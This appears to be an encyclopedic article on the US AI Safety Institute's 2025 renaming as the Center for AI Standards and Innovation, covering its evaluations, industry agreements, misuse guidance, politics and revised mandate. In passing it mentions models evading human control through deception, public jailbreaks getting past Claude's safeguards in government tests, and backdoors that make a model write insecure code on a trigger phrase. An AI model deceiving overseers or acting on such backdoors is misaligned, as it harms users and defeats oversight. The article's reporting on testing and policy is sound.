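# The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

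## What was the US AI Safety Institute?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models and to write guidance for the companies that build them. On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the office would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a rewritten list of duties. In autumn 2026 it took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names it has tested frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

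### NIST and voluntary standards

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff began testing automated fingerprint identification systems in the 1960s, so the agency was measuring other people's technology long before chatbots. Elham Tabassi, testifying to Congress on behalf of NIST's AI program in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, called NIST a "non-regulatory agency". It can measure things, publish the results and help industry agree on good practices, but it cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or order a company to hold back a release.

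The difference between a standard and a rule matters for everything AISI did. A federal rule starts with a statute in which Congress gives an agency power to regulate an area. The US-EU High-Level Regulatory Cooperation Forum's *Report on the Use of Voluntary Standards in Support of Regulation* (2009) explains that the agency then publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule, which has the force of law. A standard is an agreed definition, specification or test method that companies follow because they find it useful or their customers expect it. According to NIST's *Learn More About Standards*, an international standard has no legal status unless a regulator requires conformance to it.

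A 1996 federal law requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own, and makes NIST responsible for coordinating this. A voluntary standard can therefore become part of a regulation years later. AISI's guidance was further from having legal force, because a government office wrote it and no consensus body had adopted it. The closest precedent was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general method for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Using it was voluntary, even though Congress had directed NIST to produce it.

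### Origins and mission

Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, dates the announcement of AISI to 1 November 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the Commerce Department needed someone to carry out the tasks the order gave it. The announcement also coincided with an international summit on AI safety in Britain, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were attending. The new institute was to work with a similar one run by the British government.

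The Department of Commerce (2023) announced that AISI would lead federal work on making AI safe and trustworthy, and would focus on testing the most capable models. AISI would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). AISI was very small by federal standards. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) lists up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, out of a NIST total of $1.46 billion.

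AISI set out its philosophy, mission and goals in a strategic vision in 2024. In announcing it, the Department of Commerce said the aim was to advance the science of AI safety and make safe and responsible innovation easier. It named two core principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. On this view, safety was a condition of innovation because people adopt technology they have reason to trust. The second principle explains why the job went to NIST, a measurement agency. Nobody had reliable methods for finding out how dangerous a model was, and NIST develops measurement methods.

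AISI's focus on "dual-use foundation models" shows most clearly what it meant by safety in practice. Biden's order defined these as large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The last risk can come from the model's own behavior as well as from a malicious user.

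### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. In autumn 2024, AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow it from beginning to end.

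Testing starts when the developer gives the evaluators access to a version of the model for a limited period before its public release. The evaluators run a trial set of tasks, read through what the model did, and fix any problems in their own prompts or software that limited its performance. Then they run the full set.

Some tasks are questions with known answers. In others the model works as an agent, taking actions as well as producing text. The testing software sends it a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with reasoning and a proposed command, the software runs the command in a sealed-off virtual environment and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. Many of the cybersecurity tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, which can be graded automatically because the agent must find a specific string of characters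 hidden in a target system. Experts also watch the model work, and red-teamers, who act as attackers, look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse.

AISI then compared a model's scores with those of older or rival models and human experts, because a score means little on its own. For biology, it used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test whose makers had already recorded how PhD-level biologists did on it. The upgraded Claude did much worse than the biologists at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting lab protocols and reading scientific figures. It did about as well as they did on data tables and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, though it beat them on sequences only when AISI gave it a programming tool with biology software.

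The evaluators then report their findings to the developer. Both institutes gave Anthropic their first results before the release, and Anthropic was free to decide what to do with them.

Scores like these don't show whether the model would actually help somebody do harm, which is the question that matters most for misuse. Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with a model than without it. A model can answer exam questions about viruses and still be of little use to a beginner at a lab bench. In an uplift study, researchers measure this help directly by having people attempt a real task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure, with the model as an assistant. These studies are slow and expensive. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that such studies could give a better indication of real-world impact than question sets do, and listed them as future work.

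Uplift also depends on who has access to the model. Most leading American developers keep their models on their own servers, so they can add safeguards or withdraw a model after release. An open-weight model's trained parameters, or "weights", can be downloaded and run by anybody. Once copies circulate widely, the developer has almost no way to recall them, so testing before release matters more. Anybody can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission, while early access to a closed model requires an agreement.

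### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI signed its first two agreements with AI companies, Anthropic and ChatGPT maker OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, AISI would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and reduce risks, and AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

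The agreements were voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding", and no law required developers to hand over their models. This was the arrangement's weak point, but it also meant AISI could start testing within weeks, without waiting for Congress.

The government can also form this sort of partnership through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets a federal laboratory do joint research with an outside partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a CRADA with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. It dates from February 2025, in AISI's last months under its old name, and led to a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. Agreements with more developers came later.

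### The first joint tests

After the memoranda, the institutes tested two models before deployment. They published results for the upgraded Claude on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped AISI on hacking, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped on biology. AISI could not have employed that range of experts itself on its $10 million budget.

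The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" is the highest score among the reference models in the same round.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best rival, November | o1 | Best rival, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: 40 public cybersecurity challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
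| AISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK institute: "apprentice" cybersecurity tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| UK institute: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

Most of these gaps are small. With 40 challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge. The clearest new capability came from o1, which solved three cryptography challenges that no other model in the comparison had solved. Otherwise, the institutes found o1 roughly level with models already on the market, but they cautioned that their copy had trouble using tools and that a better-tuned version might do better.

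Scores also changed between rounds of testing. In November, AISI gave the upgraded Claude 57% at improving machine-learning models. In December, the same Claude was among the reference models, none of which scored above 49% on what AISI described as the same sort of public challenge collection. The setup had probably changed. Whatever the cause, scores from different rounds are a poor basis for ranking models, and the institutes offered the comparisons only as an aid to scientific interpretation.

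The findings on safeguards were clearer. AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks on the upgraded Claude, and in most cases they got past the built-in safeguards it tested. The UK institute, which also used some jailbreaks of its own, routinely got past them too. NIST noted that this matched earlier research on other AI systems, and that developers have other defenses against misuse besides those tested. The December round did not cover safeguards.

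Neither test certified that a model was safe. US AISI and UK AISI wrote at the front of the Claude report that nobody should take the results to indicate whether the system was safe or fit for release. They had tested a few domains over a short period, and had spent much less than it would cost to have a person do the same tasks. Real users with more time would probably get more out of the model.

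### The draft guidance on misuse

AISI also produced advisory guidelines. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), on 15 January 2025. The guidelines did not cover accidents, only deliberate misuse by people, chiefly for weapons and cyberattacks but also for abusive sexual imagery.

The draft has seven objectives for a developer: to identify how someone might misuse the model, ideally before training it; plan for managing that risk; protect the model from theft; measure the risk; reduce it before release; watch for misuse afterward; and disclose how all this was done. To measure the risk, AISI recommended starting with automated tests that take few resources, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more resource-intensive tests only if the first results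 are worrying or unclear. AISI added that delaying the model's development might be appropriate if no available safeguard was good enough. It also suggested that open-weight developers first offer a model through a controlled online service, to learn about its effects before releasing the weights.

The second draft repeatedly draws on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what malicious people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Developers of open-weight models had an interest in this idea because a model adds little risk by explaining something dangerous that is already explained in libraries, and restricting it would burden legitimate users for almost no gain in safety. Marginal risk is harder to measure than raw ability because evaluators need to know what attackers could manage without the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute conceded that evaluators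 often cannot match an attacker's time, resources or expertise, and that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. AISI published the second draft five days before Biden left office, and comments were open until 15 March 2025.

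## How did the renaming come about?

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 without announcing any plan for AISI. Within weeks its director had left and the administration was preparing to fire most of its staff. Supporters in industry and both parties helped the office survive, and by late May the Commerce Department was choosing a new name for it.

### The first weeks under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, as the Republican platform had promised the summer before. The platform called the order "dangerous" and complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. AISI stayed open after the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up as an office of NIST. But most of its tasks had come from the order, and Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) described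 its future as uncertain. AISI had about 30 employees at the time, in Washington and San Francisco.

On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, a goal strongly supported by the Abundance Institute (2025), a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The administration had 180 days to review existing AI programs, and a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, urged it to use the review to make AISI permanent. The commentary dismissed the danger of out-of-control AI destroying humanity as speculative, but argued that highly capable models posed other serious risks that somebody had to manage.

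Lutnick seemed supportive of NIST. At his confirmation hearing in late January, he praised its scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, like the voluntary standards that had worked in cybersecurity (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Five AI policy groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy, endorsed his nomination. Axios (2025) lists his support for standard setting at NIST among their reasons.

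AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident the institute's future was "bright", as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports. Two days later, news emerged that AISI's staff would not attend the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The administration had canceled their trips along with those of other Commerce and Homeland Security officials, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), so the decision was not necessarily aimed at AISI. Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation, with advisers from the White House science office.

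Vance gave a clearer signal in his Paris speech, saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The summit had already moved away from safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts its broad program with the tight focus on safety at the two earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration, which listed making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" among its priorities. The US government did not immediately give a reason, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*.

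### The threatened layoffs

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the cuts would gut AISI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure but reported that the final number was undecided and that some employees had already received verbal notice.

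The plan was to fire probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two in a federal job and are easier to dismiss. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, was pushing for such dismissals across the government. Most of AISI's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new, so a general cut could have destroyed it even if nobody had singled it out. Axios (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the administration objected to AISI's work or was just firing whoever was easiest to fire. The administration cited waste and the national debt. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied that the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense".

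The actual cuts were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that administer the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes AISI's escape to pushback from Congress, support in the tech industry and the technical expertise of AISI's staff. That expertise may have been enough by itself, since the March dismissals spared technical staff throughout NIST. The article also reports that Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with AISI while DOGE was threatening the office. Also in March, NIST removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with AISI's outside research partners.

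### Who wanted to keep AISI

The industry had publicly supported AISI before Trump won the election. In October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to establish AISI in law and fund it (ITI and ARI, 2024). More than 60 organizations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. They argued that other countries were setting up their own safety institutes, and that without one the United States risked letting those countries "write the rules". They also wanted certainty about NIST's role.

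OpenAI gave a more practical reason in March 2025, when it asked the White House to reimagine AISI as a single "front door" to the federal government (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*). Companies using it would deal with one federal office instead of several agencies and a patchwork of state laws. AI companies had little to lose by supporting such an office, and they would have had much more to fear from a regulator.

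Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill to authorize AISI, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker cosponsored it. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu led a similar bill in the House. Neither became law. Obernolte, one of the institute's main Republican supporters, was willing to drop "safety" from its name four months before Lutnick did. In February 2025, he said he would reintroduce legislation that would also rename AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

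After Trump's return, AISI's supporters talked less about safety and more about security and China. A 10 March letter to Lutnick from trade associations and nonprofits, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), defended NIST's AI work, noted that it had begun in Trump's first term and accepted the need for a "security-focused approach". The letter did not name AISI, but a separate one from Americans for Responsible Innovation did, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). In its advice to the White House that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wanted AISI to have more power to protect national security. It argued that the most plausible AI catastrophes of the next four years involved biology and cyberattacks.

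The strongest request from Congress came on 23 May, when the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked Lutnick to expand AISI. They were worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released its R1 model in January. The House China Committee (2025) wanted AISI to test the most advanced Chinese models for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities, compare them with American ones and help companies protect their technology from theft. Lutnick included assessing Chinese systems among the duties he announced 11 days later. The letter can't have been the only reason, since he had expressed concern about Chinese models in public since March, but it gave him support from both parties for keeping the testers.

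### Who opposed it

The critics had different complaints, and the best-known of them did not call for AISI's closure. Senator Ted Cruz, the leading Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the Senate bill in 2024 because it would write into law what he called "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and big technology companies. He also objected to Biden's use of NIST to guide standards for regulating AI, and to NIST guidance that listed misinformation, environmental harm and the amplification of social biases among AI's risks. These complaints were mostly about Biden's wider AI policy and only loosely about what AISI's testers did.

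As a senator, Vance had argued that too much regulation would help established technology companies at the expense of startups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. This is a reasonable worry about licensing or mandatory tests, but it applied less to AISI because its testing was voluntary. Even so, an established company can more easily spare staff to work with government testers.

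Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, objected to the testing itself. FedScoop reports that in July 2025, a month after the renaming, he told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He singled out "x-risk evals", tests related to the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and wanted NIST to go "back to basics" and concentrate on standards. This was close to the opposite of what the House committee had asked for in May. People in the administration held both views, and Lutnick's plan partly satisfied both, since the new name put standards first and the Center kept its evaluations.

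### The abandoned name

On 29 May the administration still planned to call the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to two anonymous sources cited in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

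Five days later, on 3 June, the department announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had dropped both words that followed "AI" in the planned name. At a gala in Washington that evening, according to the society newsletter Hollywood on the Potomac, Lutnick said that "AI safety is sort of an opinion-based model", whereas the Commerce Department was "the standards department". On this view, people can disagree endlessly about whether a model is safe, but a standard gives them something definite to check it against.

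That explains why Lutnick preferred "standards" to "safety", but not why his department had apparently been ready to keep "safety" the week before. Somebody in the White House may have objected, or the earlier name may have been only one of several candidates; the public record doesn't show why it changed. The draft press release is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the duties changed along with the name. If Axios's source described the draft correctly, though, the administration had decided to keep most of the office's work before it settled on a name.

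Lutnick described a Center much like AISI. He told the gala that companies would want "a place to go", and imagined them asking, "has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to a report from the entertainment news site Deadline, reproduced by the gala's host, the Washington AI Network. In March, according to Benzinga, he had similarly proposed security evaluations led by the private sector as an alternative to traditional regulation.

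Lutnick's audience included many of the people who had wanted to keep the office. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the gala's sponsors, and Young, Obernolte and Lieu all received awards. Accounts of the change differed. The host's report, Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), says that Trump was "closing" the old institute. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", which he credited to support from both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also quotes Carson's warning that the Center still needed enough money and authority.

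Carvão and his coauthors took the new name as evidence of a real change in priorities, toward speed and away from public accountability. They had analyzed 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. About 94% of the civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41% of the submissions from big technology companies favored faster development with fewer restrictions. The commenters were not a representative sample, and they were writing about AI policy in general, but their comments do show that the administration had heard from many people who wanted more oversight before it chose a name that suggested less oversight.

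### How the British renaming differed

The British government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, days after the Paris summit. It said the institute would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI. Researchers could therefore tell fairly precisely which subjects the government was dropping, and the new name still referred to a danger.

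Lutnick was much less specific. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said he was leaving behind "censorship and regulations" that had operated "under the guise of national security", but he did not say which of AISI's projects he meant. AISI's voluntary tests of Claude and o1 were neither censorship nor regulation. He named the Center after two things the government wanted to promote, standards and innovation, and gave it the extra job of resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

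The testing changed less than either name suggests. Both governments kept it centered on security, which is narrower than safety. Carvão and colleagues write that work on security is easier to define and measure, while a commitment to safety also covers long-term risks and wider harms to society. Britain named some of the wider harms it was dropping, but people had to infer from the Center's new duties what Lutnick had dropped.

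## What did the June 2025 statement change in the mandate?

Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025 was a press release with six main bullet points, which became the Center's charter. They describe its duties but have no legal force of their own. NIST put them on its website, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats them almost word for word under the newest name, with "SI" in place of "AI".

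The Commerce Department kept AISI's testing and partnerships with other agencies, limited its guidance to security, and gave the Center new work on rival countries' AI systems and foreign regulation. The department did not present these as changes. When CIO Dive, a trade publication, asked how the new body differed from the old one, the department's press office did not immediately answer.

### The six duties beside AISI's goals

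The obvious comparison is with AISI's strategic vision of May 2024. In *From safety to secure innovation*, Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive now at the Harvard Kennedy School, quotes AISI's summary of the problems it wanted to address. They included a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI, underdeveloped testing methods, and limited coordination on AI safety within the United States and between countries.

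AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She said it was unusual for one government body to do all three, but she wanted them together because so much was still unknown. Even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain outputs, so the testers needed research to decide what to test, and the guidance had to change as the research did.

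The table sets each duty in the charter beside the nearest thing AISI was doing or planning in 2024.

| The Center's duty, June 2025 | Nearest AISI goal or practice, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidance on testing and reducing risks; standardized metrics | Narrowed from safety to security |
| Sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Voluntary tests of new models before release, for risks to national security and public safety | Kept, but narrowed |
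| Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition | Tests of frontier models, with no stated duty to assess rival countries | Mostly new |
| Look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No clear equivalent | New |
| Coordinate with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | A taskforce with most of the same agencies | Kept |
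| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and seek US dominance of international standards | Cooperation with other countries on AI safety | Mostly new; the cooperation dropped |
| No matching duty | Research on the science of AI safety | Dropped, apart from joint research with industry |
| No matching duty | Work with universities and civil society | Dropped |

"Dropped" means only that the department left the work off its list. Lutnick did not order the Center to stop any particular project, and the Center can do work that the press release doesn't mention.

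### Guidelines and standards

Under its charter, the Center is to write guidelines and best practices "to measure and improve the security of AI systems". AISI had used the word "safety" for the same job. Security mostly concerns attackers who might steal a model, trick it or use it as a weapon. Safety also covers accidents and unintended harm. Carvão thought the part of safety concerned with AI's effects on society was "clearly out of fashion" under Trump.

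The change of word made only a limited difference to AISI's main guidelines. The draft on misuse already dealt with deliberate harm, so most of it could have been published as security guidance with little rewriting. The work on synthetic content fit less well. Kelly had listed it among the subjects of AISI's guidance, and according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), in March 2024 she described watermarking as a focus of the institute. The charter does not mention watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated pictures, sound or text so that software can recognize them later.

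Lutnick also told the Center to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to help industry develop voluntary standards. This was ordinary NIST work despite the new name, but the emphasis had changed. Kelly had observed that companies, research institutes and nonprofits were all producing their own practices, and wanted a "gold standard" that would keep rising as the technology improved. Under the charter, industry develops the standards with NIST's help.

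### Agreements and evaluations

The duty to test American models has the clearest precedent, in a national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum, a directive to federal agencies, made the Commerce Department the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers", according to the Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). The department was to act through AISI, which would set up voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

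Eight months later Lutnick announced that the Center would be industry's "primary point of contact", would sign "voluntary agreements" and would lead "unclassified evaluations". The charter overlaps so closely with the memorandum that it was probably drafted using the memorandum or something copied from it. This suggests that June 2025 was not a clean break.

The memorandum was about testing frontier models before deployment, but neither "frontier" nor "pre-deployment" appears in the charter, which refers to "commercial AI systems" and "AI capabilities". On a literal reading, the Center could fulfill this duty by testing ordinary products months after they went on sale, though nothing in the charter prevented it from testing frontier models early. NIST later used "frontier" again in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which describes the Center as industry's main contact for testing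 and research on "frontier AI".

The department also narrowed the purpose of the tests. Kelly had regularly paired national security with public safety, as had AISI's announcements. The charter covers only capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", and the Center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI's published tests had been mostly about cybersecurity, biology and software, so the new limits would have excluded little of its past work and mattered more for what it might have done next.

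The statement slightly widened the Center's duty by allowing it to sign agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. AISI had already begun doing this with Scale AI in February 2025, so here too the department was writing down an existing practice.

### Rival countries' systems

Two of the six duties are largely about foreign AI, which is the biggest change in subject matter. The Center had to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition". It also had to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted in a model, for example by training it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The charter names no country, but the House committee that had written to Lutnick in May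 was worried about China.

AISI had considered adversaries too, but as parties that might steal or misuse American technology. When it set up a taskforce on national security risks in November 2024, one stated aim was to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Center also had to consider the risk of American companies and agencies building a rival country's model into their own products.

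Much of this work needs the same skills as testing American models. A team that can give Claude 40 hacking challenges can give them to a Chinese model, and if the model is open-weight, nobody has to negotiate for access. Searching for a backdoor is harder, because the testers don't know what would trigger it. Studying adoption and competition is closer to market research than to measurement. The charter added these tasks to an already small office without any mention of more staff, so time spent counting downloads of Chinese models would have to come from other work.

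The statement's only mention of "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems is in the duty about adversaries. Biden's order had treated deception as a possible danger in any advanced model, wherever its developer was based.

### Coordination with other agencies

Lutnick told the Center to develop evaluation methods and carry out assessments with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. AISI was already doing most of this. It chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, formed in November 2024, whose first members included Defense, the National Security Agency, Energy and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

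The members had agreed to develop new tests together, conduct joint risk assessments and act as attackers in red-teaming exercises. Their work covered nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as hacking, biology and chemistry. The charter's list of partners omits the National Institutes of Health and adds the science office and the wider intelligence community, but the list is introduced with "including", so the omission may not be significant. The taskforce continued after the renaming. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

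The department could easily have dropped this duty if it had wanted only a standards office, because a body that just helps companies agree on technical specifications has little need for the National Security Agency.

### Relations with other governments

The sharpest reversal was in foreign policy. When the Department of Commerce announced the strategic vision in 2024, it spoke of working "in concert with our partners around the world" so that societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust would write the rules for AI. Kelly called AI safety a global challenge and said coordination with allies would be a priority. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

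The Center's international job was to resist other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology, and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Nextgov describes this as a new international focus. The charter does not mention allies, partners or the network.

AISI had also pursued American business interests abroad. According to the same article, it had talked to allied countries about a level playing field on which companies could operate globally. Kelly also mentioned a new plan for global engagement on AI standards, released in July 2024. AISI had pursued those interests by trying to agree with other governments on how to handle AI's risks, whereas the Center's instructions describe foreign governments mainly as a source of unwanted rules.

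The new duty could conflict with the Center's testing. Suppose the Center finds that an American model's safeguards work well and shares the results with European officials who are deciding how strictly to regulate the model. Those officials would know that the Center also had instructions to argue against strict regulation, and they could reasonably wonder whether it would have shared an unfavorable result.

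Carvão wrote in his first reaction that the Commerce Department might use the Center's work to support its trade policy and AI diplomacy, and he approved of more active diplomacy. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists the June change among the events that made Europeans think the United States was retreating from AI safety.

### What stayed in place

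The Center remained part of NIST. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, repeated this a week after the announcement in slides for the agency's outside advisory committee (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*), and said the Center would work with NIST's other AI programs. This kept the testers among measurement scientists, but it also left them under the Commerce Secretary, who could change their duties as easily as Lutnick just had.

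As with AISI, AI companies had no obligations to the Center beyond what they had agreed to. Lutnick could have asked Congress for the power to compel companies, but he plainly did not want it.

The Center also kept its role as industry's main contact. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, welcomed this, saying that one main office for testing and research would encourage "focused collaboration" and that the Center could bring "clarity and consistency" to American AI testing.

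The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in the statement that the Center would regularly coordinate with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a detail that attracted little attention. BIS administers export controls, so unlike NIST it has regulatory power over companies. The Center could only publish and advise, but its findings could reach BIS, which had legal authority to act on them.

### "Under the guise of national security"

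Lutnick justified the change by saying that censorship and regulations had long been used "under the guise of national security", and he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." As a description of AISI, this is wrong about regulation, and the claim of censorship is unsupported.

AISI was "not a regulatory organization", as Kelly said in 2024. Its tests were voluntary, and innovators could ignore any draft guidelines that limited them.

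Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole. Biden's executive order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) notes. The complaint fits that order much better than it fits AISI, because the order imposed a real obligation and was partly about security risks. But Trump had already revoked the order in January, so renaming AISI could not have lifted the requirement.

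The charge of censorship is harder to assess because Lutnick gave no example. A fair version of it would be about informal pressure, since a company that wants to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department might follow even an officially optional suggestion about what its chatbot should refuse to discuss. In a later report on government pressure over speech, the Senate Commerce Committee recommended that Congress enact safeguards to stop federal AI programs from curtailing speech, and it gave the Center as an example of such a program.

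That recommendation is a warning about what could happen, so it gives little support to Lutnick's complaint about censorship. The committee used the Center's new name, so it evidently did not think the renaming had solved the problem. The department also wrote no protection for speech into the charter, and none of the six duties prohibits censorship, which is strange if Lutnick believed AISI had been censoring people.

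Lutnick's wording was also confusing, which was unfortunate in a statement introducing a center for standards. He said innovators would be freed from "these standards", then promised in the next sentence that their systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvão called this "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick probably meant that Biden's rules were going and that the new administration's requirements would be acceptable.

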